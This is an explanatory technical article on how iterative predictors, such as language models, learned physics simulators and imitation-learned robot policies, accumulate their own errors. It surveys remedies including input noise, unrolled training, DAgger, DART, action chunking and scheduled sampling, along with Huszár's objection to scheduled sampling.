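# Training iterative predictors to withstand their own errors: input noise, scheduled sampling and related methods

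## Why a model that reads its own output can go wrong

An iterative predictor predicts one step ahead, then uses its prediction as the input for the next step. A language model, for example, reads the text so far, adds one word (or piece of a word), and reads the lengthened text to produce the next. Many learned simulators, which are neural networks used in place of the equations of a physical system, work the same way. A simulator of a thrown ball might take the ball's position and velocity and predict what both will be a hundredth of a second later, so three hundred steps give three seconds of flight. Nothing outside the loop corrects a mistake, so if one step predicts a velocity that is slightly too high, the next step starts from that velocity, and the ball's predicted position gets further off with every step.

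A rollout is a run in which the model repeatedly takes its own last output as its next input. Rollouts are often long. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a model that predicts the state of a four-legged robot fifty times a second. Robot controllers train inside the model for 100 steps at a time, and its published test runs for 368 steps.

### Errors, and how training sees them

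*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), a paper on planning from images, defines both one-step error and rollout error. Here xₙ is the true state at step n, yₙ is the state that the rollout has reached, and F is the learned step map, which takes one full state to the next. The one-step error, F(xₙ) − xₙ₊₁, is the error of a single prediction made from a correct input. The rollout error, yₙ − xₙ, is the difference between the rollout and the truth after n steps from a shared start. The two errors are equal at the first step and generally differ from the second step onward.

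Text has no single true continuation, so subtracting a prediction from the truth is of little use there. The main concern is drift, the gradual departure of a rollout from realistic or correct states. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) similarly distinguishes two errors for systems with randomness. The first is the error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, given a true current state. The second is the long-run difference between the states the model visits and those the real system visits.

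Standard training addresses only the one-step error. It uses teacher forcing, a term that Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989, which means that every input comes from the true data. In use, the network receives its own predictions instead, as *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) describes. For text, teacher forcing follows from elementary probability, because the probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Maximizing the probability of the training text therefore means predicting each word from the true words before it, as *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out.

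In training the model reads correct words, but in use it reads its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias, a term that also covers the harm it causes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained that an early mistake can put the model in a situation unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another bad choice, which takes it even further from that data.

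*Generalization in Generation* observes that a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution under teacher forcing, so exposure bias doesn't show that teacher forcing is wrong in principle. The paper treats exposure bias as a question of how the model generalizes to contexts absent from its training data. But real models never match the training distribution exactly. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a learned simulator always differs somewhat from its target, so its rollouts settle among somewhat different states from those in the data. The harm depends on how far the rollouts stray from the data and how the model behaves in the states they reach.

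### Two sources of rollout error

Some errors grow for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Suppose the ball is bouncing among round posts, as in a pinball machine. Two balls that start a millimetre apart strike the first post at slightly different points and leave at different angles, so they strike the next post further apart. Even a perfect simulator would turn a small error in the starting position into a large one. Systems in which small differences grow exponentially are chaotic, and the weather is the best-known example. Edward Lorenz came across the effect when he reran a weather model from rounded starting values and the new run diverged from the original. The average rate of growth is the system's Lyapunov exponent, λ. Over a time t, a small difference grows by a factor of about e^(λt), until it is as large as the difference between two unrelated states.

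The model can also make extra errors because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. For example, the rollout might put the ball one millimetre inside the floor. No real ball does this, so no training example contains it, and training has not constrained what the network predicts from that state. The network may predict that the ball sinks further.

The appendix to *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) separates these sources in one line of algebra. With T for the true step and F for the learned one,

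yₙ₊₁ − xₙ₊₁ = [F(yₙ) − T(yₙ)] + [T(yₙ) − T(xₙ)].

The first bracket is the new error the model makes at the state it has actually reached, yₙ, such as the ball in the floor. Teacher forcing keeps the model's error small at true states xₙ, but this doesn't guarantee a small error at yₙ. Training on imperfect inputs aims to reduce the error there. The second bracket is the effect of the true dynamics on the error already present, and changing the model doesn't change those dynamics.

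One can also split the same total error into the one-step error at the true state, F(xₙ) − T(xₙ), and the model's response to a wrong input, F(yₙ) − F(xₙ). This split is easier to measure. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) use it in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, and note that ordinary training and validation control only the first part. The second part depends on how much a small input error changes the step map's output. Developers rarely check this sensitivity. If a model makes extra errors at unfamiliar states, they appear in the second part as a sensitivity greater than the real system's.

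A network can amplify errors much faster than the system it models. Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem in which small differences grow at a rate of about 0.1 per unit of time. Two of the networks predicted the next state directly and amplified errors at rates of 48 and 60. With time steps of a thousandth of a unit, an error in these networks grows more than a hundredfold in 100 steps, while the real system would enlarge it by about one percent, so chaos explains almost none of the growth. The other 27 networks estimated a rate of change, which a numerical formula then used to update the current state. Their error growth rates stayed at or below 0.34, without any training on imperfect inputs.

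Changing the model's design can also reduce sensitivity. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) penalizes sensitivity directly during training and recommends combining the penalty with methods that deal with unfamiliar inputs.

In chaotic systems, a model's sensitivity to errors in its input has a lower limit if the model is to match the real dynamics. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), which tests compact networks on fluid and other physical simulations, puts this limit at e^(λΔt) per step, where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent and Δt is the length of the step. Further training on rollouts can then trade one kind of error against another but can't stop the exponential growth. A model could get below the limit only by responding to its input less than the real system does. According to *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, weakening the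 dependence on the current state makes rollouts more robust but the predicted motion less accurate. In the extreme case, a weather model that always returned the seasonal average would never drift, but it would be useless for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

### What fifty steps do to a small error

A simple calculation puts the two parts together. Let each step multiply the existing error by a and add a new error e. Starting from a perfect state, the error is e after one step, e + ae after two, and e + ae + a²e after three. After k steps the sum is

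e(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1),

or simply ke when a is exactly 1. Ainslie and colleagues use this formula to predict rollout error without running the rollout, and *Small Models, Strong Priors* derives the same expression as an upper limit. Everything depends on which side of 1 the multiplier falls.

| Multiplier a | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | e | 6.5e | 10e | 10e |
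| 1 | e | 10e | 50e | 100e |
| 1.1 | e | 16e | 1,164e | about 138,000e |

All three models have the same one-step error, so testing single predictions would not distinguish them. At a = 0.9, old errors fade quickly enough that the total never exceeds 10e, even though each step adds a new one. At a = 1.1, the first error alone has grown more than a hundredfold by the fiftieth step. Better one-step accuracy only delays this growth. If e is cut to a tenth, the total after 50 steps is still 116 times the original e, more than ten times the total for the a = 0.9 model with e unchanged. Halving e delays any given level of error by only about seven steps.

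In real systems, a state has many components, errors in some directions grow while others shrink, successive errors can partly cancel, and errors stop growing once the rollout no longer bears any relation to the true trajectory. The reversal in the table still occurs in practice. Singh trained the robot simulator in two ways, with teacher forcing and on its own eight-step rollouts, and held out each of ten recorded episodes in turn. One step ahead, the teacher-forced version had 0.90 times the error of the other. It had 1.5 times the error at 24 steps, twice the error at 100 steps and five times the error at 368 steps, where it had the larger error on all ten episodes. After two seconds, its joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the version trained on rollouts.

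Singh also measured the multiplier as a rate of growth per second. The rate was +0.61 for models trained to predict a single step, +0.44 for those trained on two of their own steps, −0.43 for those trained on eight, and −1.38 for those trained on 32. Over the 7.4 seconds of the longest test, a rate of +0.61 would enlarge a small error about ninetyfold, while a rate of −0.43 would shrink it to about 4 percent of its original size. The robot, its gait and the task were the same throughout, so the difference came from training.

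The multiplier alone is no better a guide than the one-step error alone. Of the simulators that Singh tested, 17 did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, and 15 of those had a growth rate at or below zero. Those 15 did not amplify errors, but they added too much new error at every step. The simulator that the robot model's developers had released had low errors despite a growth rate of +0.70. It had learned from about 750 times as much data, possibly including the test episodes, and if e is small enough, errors can stay low over a limited number of steps even with a multiplier above 1.

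### Two families of remedy

If a model goes wrong because it has seen only correct inputs, the obvious remedy is to train it on incorrect ones, which designers get in two ways. The first is to add artificial noise, a small random change to each position or pixel, to the true inputs. This takes almost no extra computation because the model doesn't have to be run to produce the noise. The second is to train on inputs that the model itself has produced. Methods of this kind include scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces true words with predicted ones; unrolled training, in which the model takes several steps on its own outputs before or while the loss is computed; and on-policy data, which are examples gathered from the states or texts that the learner reaches. These methods need extra runs of the model, and the gain can come with a larger one-step error. *Small Models, Strong Priors*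 reports a test on a simulated layer of turbulent gas in which unrolled training over eight steps lowered the typical error between steps 27 and 56 from 1.02 to 0.90 but raised the one-step error from 0.147 to 0.160. An error of 1 is about the size of the gas's own variation, so the late forecasts were still poor.

Artificial noise may not resemble the errors that the model really makes. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a simulator of granular materials such as sand, uses noise but finds it only a partial solution. The noise shifts each particle slightly and independently, whereas the model's own errors are correlated in space and time. For example, a whole region of grains may slide too far in the same direction, step after step. A designer must also decide how strong the noise should be, and *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* criticizes an earlier simulator trained with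 noise because this could only be set by trial and error.

Inputs from the model's own rollouts necessarily contain the kind of errors the model makes at that point in training. The difficulty is choosing the right target for a wrong input. Ranzato and colleagues give an example from text. The true sentence is "I took a long walk", and the model has so far written "I took a walk". If the target is still the fifth word of the true sentence, training pushes the model towards writing "walk" again.

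Anyone who trains a physical simulator, or adds noise to any model's inputs, faces the same choice. If the ball in the training input is slightly too far left, the target could be where physics would take it from there, still too far left. Or the target could be where the undisturbed ball went, in which case the model learns to remove the error as well as predict the motion.

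## Robots that learn from demonstrations: showing them how to recover

An expert can give a robot the right response to a wrong input. Imitation learning uses demonstrations by an expert, either a person or a program, to train a policy, which is a function that turns what the robot observes into an action. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, records what the expert observed and did, then trains the policy to predict the action from the observation. Like teacher forcing, it takes every training input from a correct run.

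A policy's errors affect its later inputs indirectly, because each action moves the robot and the next observation depends on where the robot is. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain hardly any views from the edge of the road or examples of steering back from it. Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a car in the late 1980s, ran into this problem. As Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART*, the car would steer towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

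### How fast the cost can grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how much damage this can do in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

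Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert visits. The chance that it makes a mistake during the run is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may be in states that the training data do not cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is the product of these two bounds at most, or T²ε.

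Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a model errs at rate ε when it reads the correct previous output. When it reads its own outputs instead, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

This happens when the output is yes-or-no and one mistake makes all later answers wrong until a second mistake corrects them. At one mistake per thousand predictions, the formula gives 4.7 wrong answers in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If mistakes did not carry over, there would be 0.1 and 0.2.

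A better bound follows if ε is the rate of disagreement in the states that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout. The policy then takes over one more step at a time, from the beginning. Each handover changes a single action, in a state that the policy has reached. It adds nothing to the cost if the policy agrees with the expert and at most u if it doesn't. They disagree in these states at rate ε, so the T handovers add at most uTε.

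Whether this is an improvement depends on u. If the expert could return the car to its lane within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the car has gone over a cliff, no expert can help, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

A policy can only learn to act well in the states it reaches if the training data include them, but those states depend on the policy, which depends on the data. An earlier method, SEARN (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009), trains in rounds and mixes each new policy at random with the previous ones, so that control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, produces a single policy instead of a random mixture:

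1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy controls the robot, which reaches states of its own.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

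If the policy has driven the car to the edge of the road, the label is the steering that brings it back. The expert can also keep control for a random share of the steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the training data with states that a better one would never reach. Scheduled sampling later adapted this gradual handover to text generation.

DAgger's guarantee rests on a result from online learning, the study of learners that face a new test in every round. In DAgger, each test is the set of states that the latest policy reaches. Under suitable conditions, a learner that always retrains on all the data so far has "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches ε_N, the error of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one of the learner's policies must then have an error of about ε_N or less on the states it reaches itself.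 With enough runs per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant.

The proof requires an expert who can label any state. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which regularized linear models have but deep networks generally don't. The bound is useful only if a single policy fits all the collected states. These states are more varied than the expert's own, so ε_N may well be larger than behaviour cloning's error on its easier data.

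Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track where the kart could fall off into space. A person supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. With a method similar to SEARN, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

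In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each action. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got Mario stuck right up against one. Its training data contained no such positions. DAgger collected them, along with the expert's action for each. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, Mario then travelled an average of 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round.

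The third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is closest to text generation. A model that treated each letter separately got 82 percent right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6 percent when training used the true previous letter, and to 85.5 percent with DAgger. The gain is modest, but the previous letter is only a small part of the input, and the model's earlier mistakes don't affect the image of the current letter.

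Collecting the labels is difficult, however. Laskey and colleagues point out that people find it tedious to correct a robot they are not controlling, that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, and that a half-trained policy can take a physical robot into dangerous states. In their simulation of a walking humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80 percent less reward than the expert, and a physical robot that fell as often might be damaged.

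### DART: disturbing the expert

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) leaves the expert in control throughout but adds a random disturbance to each command before it reaches the robot. If the arm moves further left than the expert intended, the expert steers right, and the recording then includes an example of recovery. The training target is the action the expert intended, without the disturbance. Adding noise to a stored camera image or position would not provide such a target, because nobody would have shown what to do in the altered state.

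The disturbance should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. DART estimates them by training a policy on the demonstrations gathered so far and comparing its actions with the expert's. With π(x) for the policy's action in state x and π*(x) for the expert's, the covariance of the noise is

Σ̂ = average of [π(x) − π*(x)][π(x) − π*(x)]ᵀ

over the demonstrated states. The diagonal of this matrix gives the typical squared error in each component of the action, and the other entries record which errors tend to occur together. A policy that often misjudges sideways movement but rarely height will therefore produce mostly sideways noise.

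These errors come from states near the expert's path, where the policy is most accurate. DART therefore rescales the matrix to Σ = αΣ̂/(T tr Σ̂), where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the diagonal entries and α is the designer's guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run. The expert then gives more demonstrations with the new noise, and the policy trains on all the demonstrations. The cycle can repeat without the policy having to control the robot during data collection.

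Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated bodies that had to walk or run, with trained policies as the experts. DART matched DAgger's performance on all four. On the humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computing time, and its noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5 percent. Untuned noise of equal strength in every direction did poorly.

Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49 percent of trials. DART succeeded in 79 percent with noise at three times the measured variance and in 72 percent at six times. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the operators.

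*Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (Laskey, Powers and colleagues, 2017) applies fitted noise to a bed-making robot. A person marks where the robot should grasp a sheet, and the noise shifts that point. Ten undisturbed demonstrations were enough to fit the noise, which was wider horizontally than vertically, probably because the corner of the sheet varied more in that direction. After 50 demonstrations, the robot covered 96 percent of a half-size bed with unfamiliar objects lying on it.

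### The expert must still succeed

DART's analysis assumes that the disturbance does not change how the expert behaves, which Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for people. DART can also go wrong when demonstrations vary in quality. In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated excavator to strip soil, using equal numbers of good demonstrations and ones that dug too shallowly. DART's noise grew from round to round until the demonstrations themselves showed dangerous oscillations.

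This happens because a policy that learns from both deep and shallow digging settles between the two, so its actions differ from both. The covariance formula counts that difference as learner error and increases the noise, which makes the next demonstrations worse. When Tahara and colleagues gave DART only the good demonstrations, the noise stayed under control and the policy reached the desired performance, though slowly, because it had half the data.

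Their remedy keeps the poor demonstrations but weights each one by the amount of soil it moved, both when training the policy and when setting the noise. They tested it on a scale-model excavator, which two people operated with joysticks to dig plastic beads. Half the demonstrations were deliberately poor. The weighted method did as well as the good demonstrations, and significantly better than DART or behaviour cloning on the same data.

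Even perfect demonstrations can cause a similar problem if there is more than one right action. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that sweeps two boxes off a table and may start with either. A policy that can represent only one action per state may average the two choices and head between the boxes. Oh and colleagues instead fit a policy that allows several actions in each state and estimate the noise around each action. *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation* (2023) extends the approach to long tasks that are partly automatic. It disturbs the operator's manual actions, so the policy that switches between manual and automatic operation is also trained on a wider range of states.

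### When the length of the task does not matter

The T²ε bound might suggest that behaviour cloning is bound to fail on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it often need not. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the set Π of policies under consideration contains the expert's, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. Behaviour cloning on n demonstrations then loses at most

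8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

in expected reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the set. T does not appear in the formula at all.

The older bound is based on the rate of mistakes per step, so it has to cover the worst case, in which each mistake ruins a different run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. If that share is 1 percent, the expected loss is at most 1 percent of R, however long the runs are. The share is the same whether the expert or the policy controls the run, because both choose the same actions until they first disagree, and later mistakes don't change the count.

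For this to work, training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Summed over a run, it measures the probability of the whole sequence of actions, as the teacher-forcing loss does for a sentence. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and DAgger regains its advantage.

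If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R is as large as T, and the loss grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this linear growth for every set of policies, even with expert labels on the learner's own states. The result is less favourable for experts whose actions vary at random, because the number of demonstrations required can grow with T² when every step earns a reward. The main bound also does not cover policies that cannot represent the expert, which is where Laskey and colleagues expect noise to help.

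### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Counting runs without a mistake makes sense when the actions are letters or chess moves, but not when they are steering angles, because a learned policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner's average distance from the expert's action shrinks as 1/n with n examples, yet the rate of exact agreement remains zero. Every run then contains a mistake, so bounds based on exact agreement give no useful guarantee. The learner's performance depends instead on whether small errors grow.

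They can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single number x that the robot should keep near zero:

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ.

Here uₜ is the action, ρ is greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows ξ and keeps x at exactly zero, so the demonstrations contain no information about the sign. Suppose the learner starts with a small error and responds with u = kx. Each step multiplies the error by ρ + k if ξ is +1 and by k − ρ if ξ is −1. With ρ = 1.1, choosing k = −1.1 removes the error in one step in the first case but multiplies it by −2.2 at each step in the second. No choice of k makes both multipliers smaller than 1 in absolute value.

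This toy system is unstable without control, but the paper's main theorem covers systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control, so disturbances die out. The proof uses two such systems whose demonstrations look the same, although the expert's policy for either would destabilize the other. The theorem applies to any training method that returns a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For each such method, the error on some task in this family grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and for any method that learns only from the expert's undisturbed runs, this happens on at least one task.

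In a simulation of the stable construction, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while rollout error rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system corrected itself unless a policy responded to its state in the wrong way.

These results describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on a simulated walker with continuous actions and found no loss of performance on longer runs, so continuous actions alone don't make a policy fail. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the exponential growth disappears, even for simple behaviour cloning, if the expert can stabilize the system and the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's path. Those demonstrations include the expert's responses to deviations, unlike the demonstrations at exactly zero.

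### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that robot builders already use. In action chunking, the policy chooses a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries them out before the policy reads the state again. If the system is stable without control, a deviation has time to shrink before the policy can respond badly to it.

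As a rough example, suppose that the system shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size at each step and that each new decision can triple it. With a decision at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 2.7 per step. With one decision every 11 steps, it changes by a factor of at most 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, over the whole chunk, so the deviation shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the squared error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of T. They assume that the learned policy is consistent with some stable model of the system, though that model need not be accurate.

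In their tests on a simulated tool-hanging task, training the policy to predict further ahead was not enough to get most of the benefit; the robot also had to execute the chunks. The policy chose positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm there and kept it stable. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions. As in DART, they train the learner on the intended actions, but the noise is equally strong in every direction and they collect data only once. If the expert can stabilize the system and both the system and the policies are smooth, the error grows at most in proportion to T. The noise doesn't have to match the learner's errors, because both enter through the robot's actions. The system amplifies some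 deviations more than others, and those are the easiest to see in the noisy runs.

Some of the demonstrations should be recorded without noise. Noise can shift the average path of a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on noisy runs can still make errors on the normal path, however well it fits its data. Mixing noisy and noise-free runs lets the designer use stronger noise. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, and on the humanoid it could do better than either. Using the noisy actions as training targets ruined the policy at a noise level where using the intended actions still improved it.

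This seems to contradict the poor results for equal noise in the DART experiments. One possible reason is the strength of the noise. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 in every component of the action, while the level that Zhang and colleagues call sizable changed each component by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Another possible reason is that the experts on HalfCheetah and the humanoid were trained policies, whose responses do not get worse through surprise or fatigue. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots, where even a small disturbance could make the expert fail.

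## Image captions: scheduled sampling and the objection to it

An expert can show a robot how to recover from a mistake, but a model learning to write captions usually has no such expert. It learns from photographs and the captions people wrote for them. If the model starts a caption differently from the person, the data don't contain the right continuation. Bengio and colleagues developed scheduled sampling for tasks like this one. Like DAgger, it gradually lets the model's own outputs determine more of its inputs during training, but it keeps the person's caption as the target throughout.

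The captioning model is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state that summarizes what it has read. Its first input is an encoding of the photograph, supplied as though it were a word. In training, the model works through a true caption from left to right. At each position it predicts the next word, and the loss measures how much probability it gave to the true one. The algorithm then chooses the model's next input at random. With probability ε it supplies the true word, and otherwise it supplies a word from the model, which is either drawn from the predicted probabilities or the most probable word. Setting ε to 1 gives teacher forcing, while setting it to 0 makes the model read only its own words, as it does in use.

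An untrained model's words are almost random, so ε starts high and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules, in which i counts the batches of examples so far and the constants k and c set the speed:

- Linear decay: εᵢ = max(ε_min, k − ci), where ε_min is the lowest value allowed.
- Exponential decay: εᵢ = kⁱ, with k below 1.
- Inverse sigmoid decay: εᵢ = k/(k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1.

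The captioning experiments used the inverse sigmoid schedule, which keeps ε high at first and then lowers it quickly. With k = 1,000, for example, ε falls to 0.9 after about 4,700 batches, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.1 after about 9,100.

The algorithm flips the coin separately for every word. Flipping it once per caption gave results as poor as keeping ε at 0 throughout, probably because early in training each wrong word led to more wrong words.

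Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the loss. In scheduled sampling, this calculation ignores the possibility that a change in the parameters could make the model sample a different word, which would affect every later prediction. The algorithm treats the sampled word as a fixed input. The model therefore learns to cope with its wrong words, but it doesn't learn to avoid them from the later losses they cause.

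### Results for captions

Bengio and colleagues trained on 75,000 photographs from MSCOCO, which has five human captions per photograph, and tested on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that a caption shares with the human ones. CIDEr also measures overlap but gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and higher scores are better on both.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
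| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Only the model's own words | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling improved both scores, though a third measure, METEOR, rose only from 24.2 to 24.3. Combining five models trained this way gave a CIDEr score of 98.7, compared with 95.7 for ten teacher-forced models. A system that used the method came first in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge.

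The version with random words tests whether any disturbance would have done as well. It drew each replacement word uniformly from the 8,857-word vocabulary, and produced just over half of scheduled sampling's gain in CIDEr and a little under a quarter of its gain in BLEU-4. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from noise itself, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on the previous word, and the rest from training on the model's own errors.

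That split is only rough, because the differences are small and each method has only one score. The random version also disturbs many more inputs at the same ε, because a random word is almost always wrong, while the model's own word often matches the true one.

### Parsing and speech

Bengio and colleagues also trained a model that reads a sentence and writes out its grammatical structure as a sequence of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised its F1 score from 86.54 to 88.08. F1 combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the model finds. The model overfitted because it had only 40,000 training sentences, so the researchers could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced exposure bias or just the overfitting.

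In speech recognition, both the benefit and the drawback were much larger. The model labels each short frame of a recording with one of 180 classes of speech sound, using the sound in that frame and the label of the previous frame. The table shows the percentage of frames with the wrong label.

| Share of true labels in training | Error after a true previous label | Error when the model reads its own labels |
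|---|---|---|
| 100% (teacher forcing) | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| 90% falling to 50% | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| 50% falling to 0% | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| 25% falling to 0% | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 0% throughout | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The middle column comes from validation recordings and the right-hand column from test recordings, so small differences between them mean little. It is still clear that the model with the lowest one-step error performs worst in use.

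Several frames in a row often have the same label, so a teacher-forced model can do well in training by relying heavily on the previous label and too little on the sound. In use, the previous label is often wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on its own labels learned, in effect, to ignore them and rely on the sound. This explanation fits the last three rows, where the two error rates are nearly equal, because whether the previous label is true doesn't matter if the model ignores it. Such a model is barely affected by its own past errors, and it can still label each frame because every frame brings new sound.

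### Huszár's objection

The target stays tied to the true caption, so training can push the model towards a mistake, as in Ranzato and colleagues' example of the repeated "walk". Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, showed that the problem is systematic, because it changes what the best possible model would learn.

A language of two-letter strings makes this easy to check. The first letter is A or B with equal probability, and the second repeats it, so the data contain only AA and BB. A model trained with teacher forcing can learn this exactly. Suppose instead that the model's own samples replace half of the first letters during training, while the targets still come from the data. When the model's input is A, half the time that A is the true first letter, and the target is A. The other half of the time, the A has replaced a letter that was equally likely to be A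 or B, so the target is also equally likely to be A or B. The target is therefore A in ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ of these cases, and the loss is lowest when the model repeats A with probability 0.75. When this model generates text, a quarter of its output is AB or BA, which never occur in the data. If every first letter in training comes from the model, the input carries no information about the target, and the loss is lowest when the model repeats the letter with probability 0.5.

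More data or a larger network would not help, because the fault is in the targets. Huszár wrote the objective for two symbols, x₁ and x₂, as

KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε · E_P KL[P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)] + (1 − ε) · E_Q KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z)].

P is the distribution of the data, Q is the model's, and z is the first symbol that the model reads. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they match. E_P and E_Q are averages over first symbols from the data and from the model. In the last term, P(x₂) does not depend on z, because the model's sample says nothing about the second symbol of the true sequence. Once the model has the right probabilities for the first symbol, the minimum is at

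Q(x₂|z) = εP(x₂|z) + (1 − ε)P(x₂).

In the two-letter language, the probability of a repeat is then (1 + ε)/2. Statisticians call such an objective improper because the true distribution does not minimize it.

As ε falls to 0, the best model gives each position its own fixed word frequencies, regardless of the preceding words. Huszár compares it to a network that uses its internal state only as a counter. Earlier mistakes would not affect such a model's predictions, but it could not write a coherent sentence.

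### Why it could still help

Huszár guessed that training had stopped before it converged, and that the gain was a lucky result of the stopping point, the schedule and the kind of network. Consistent with this, the models trained with sampling in the speech experiment reached their best validation accuracy after about nine epochs (passes through the data) and then got worse, while the teacher-forced ones took about 14. Bengio and colleagues had a different explanation, that the missing part of the gradient made training inexact.

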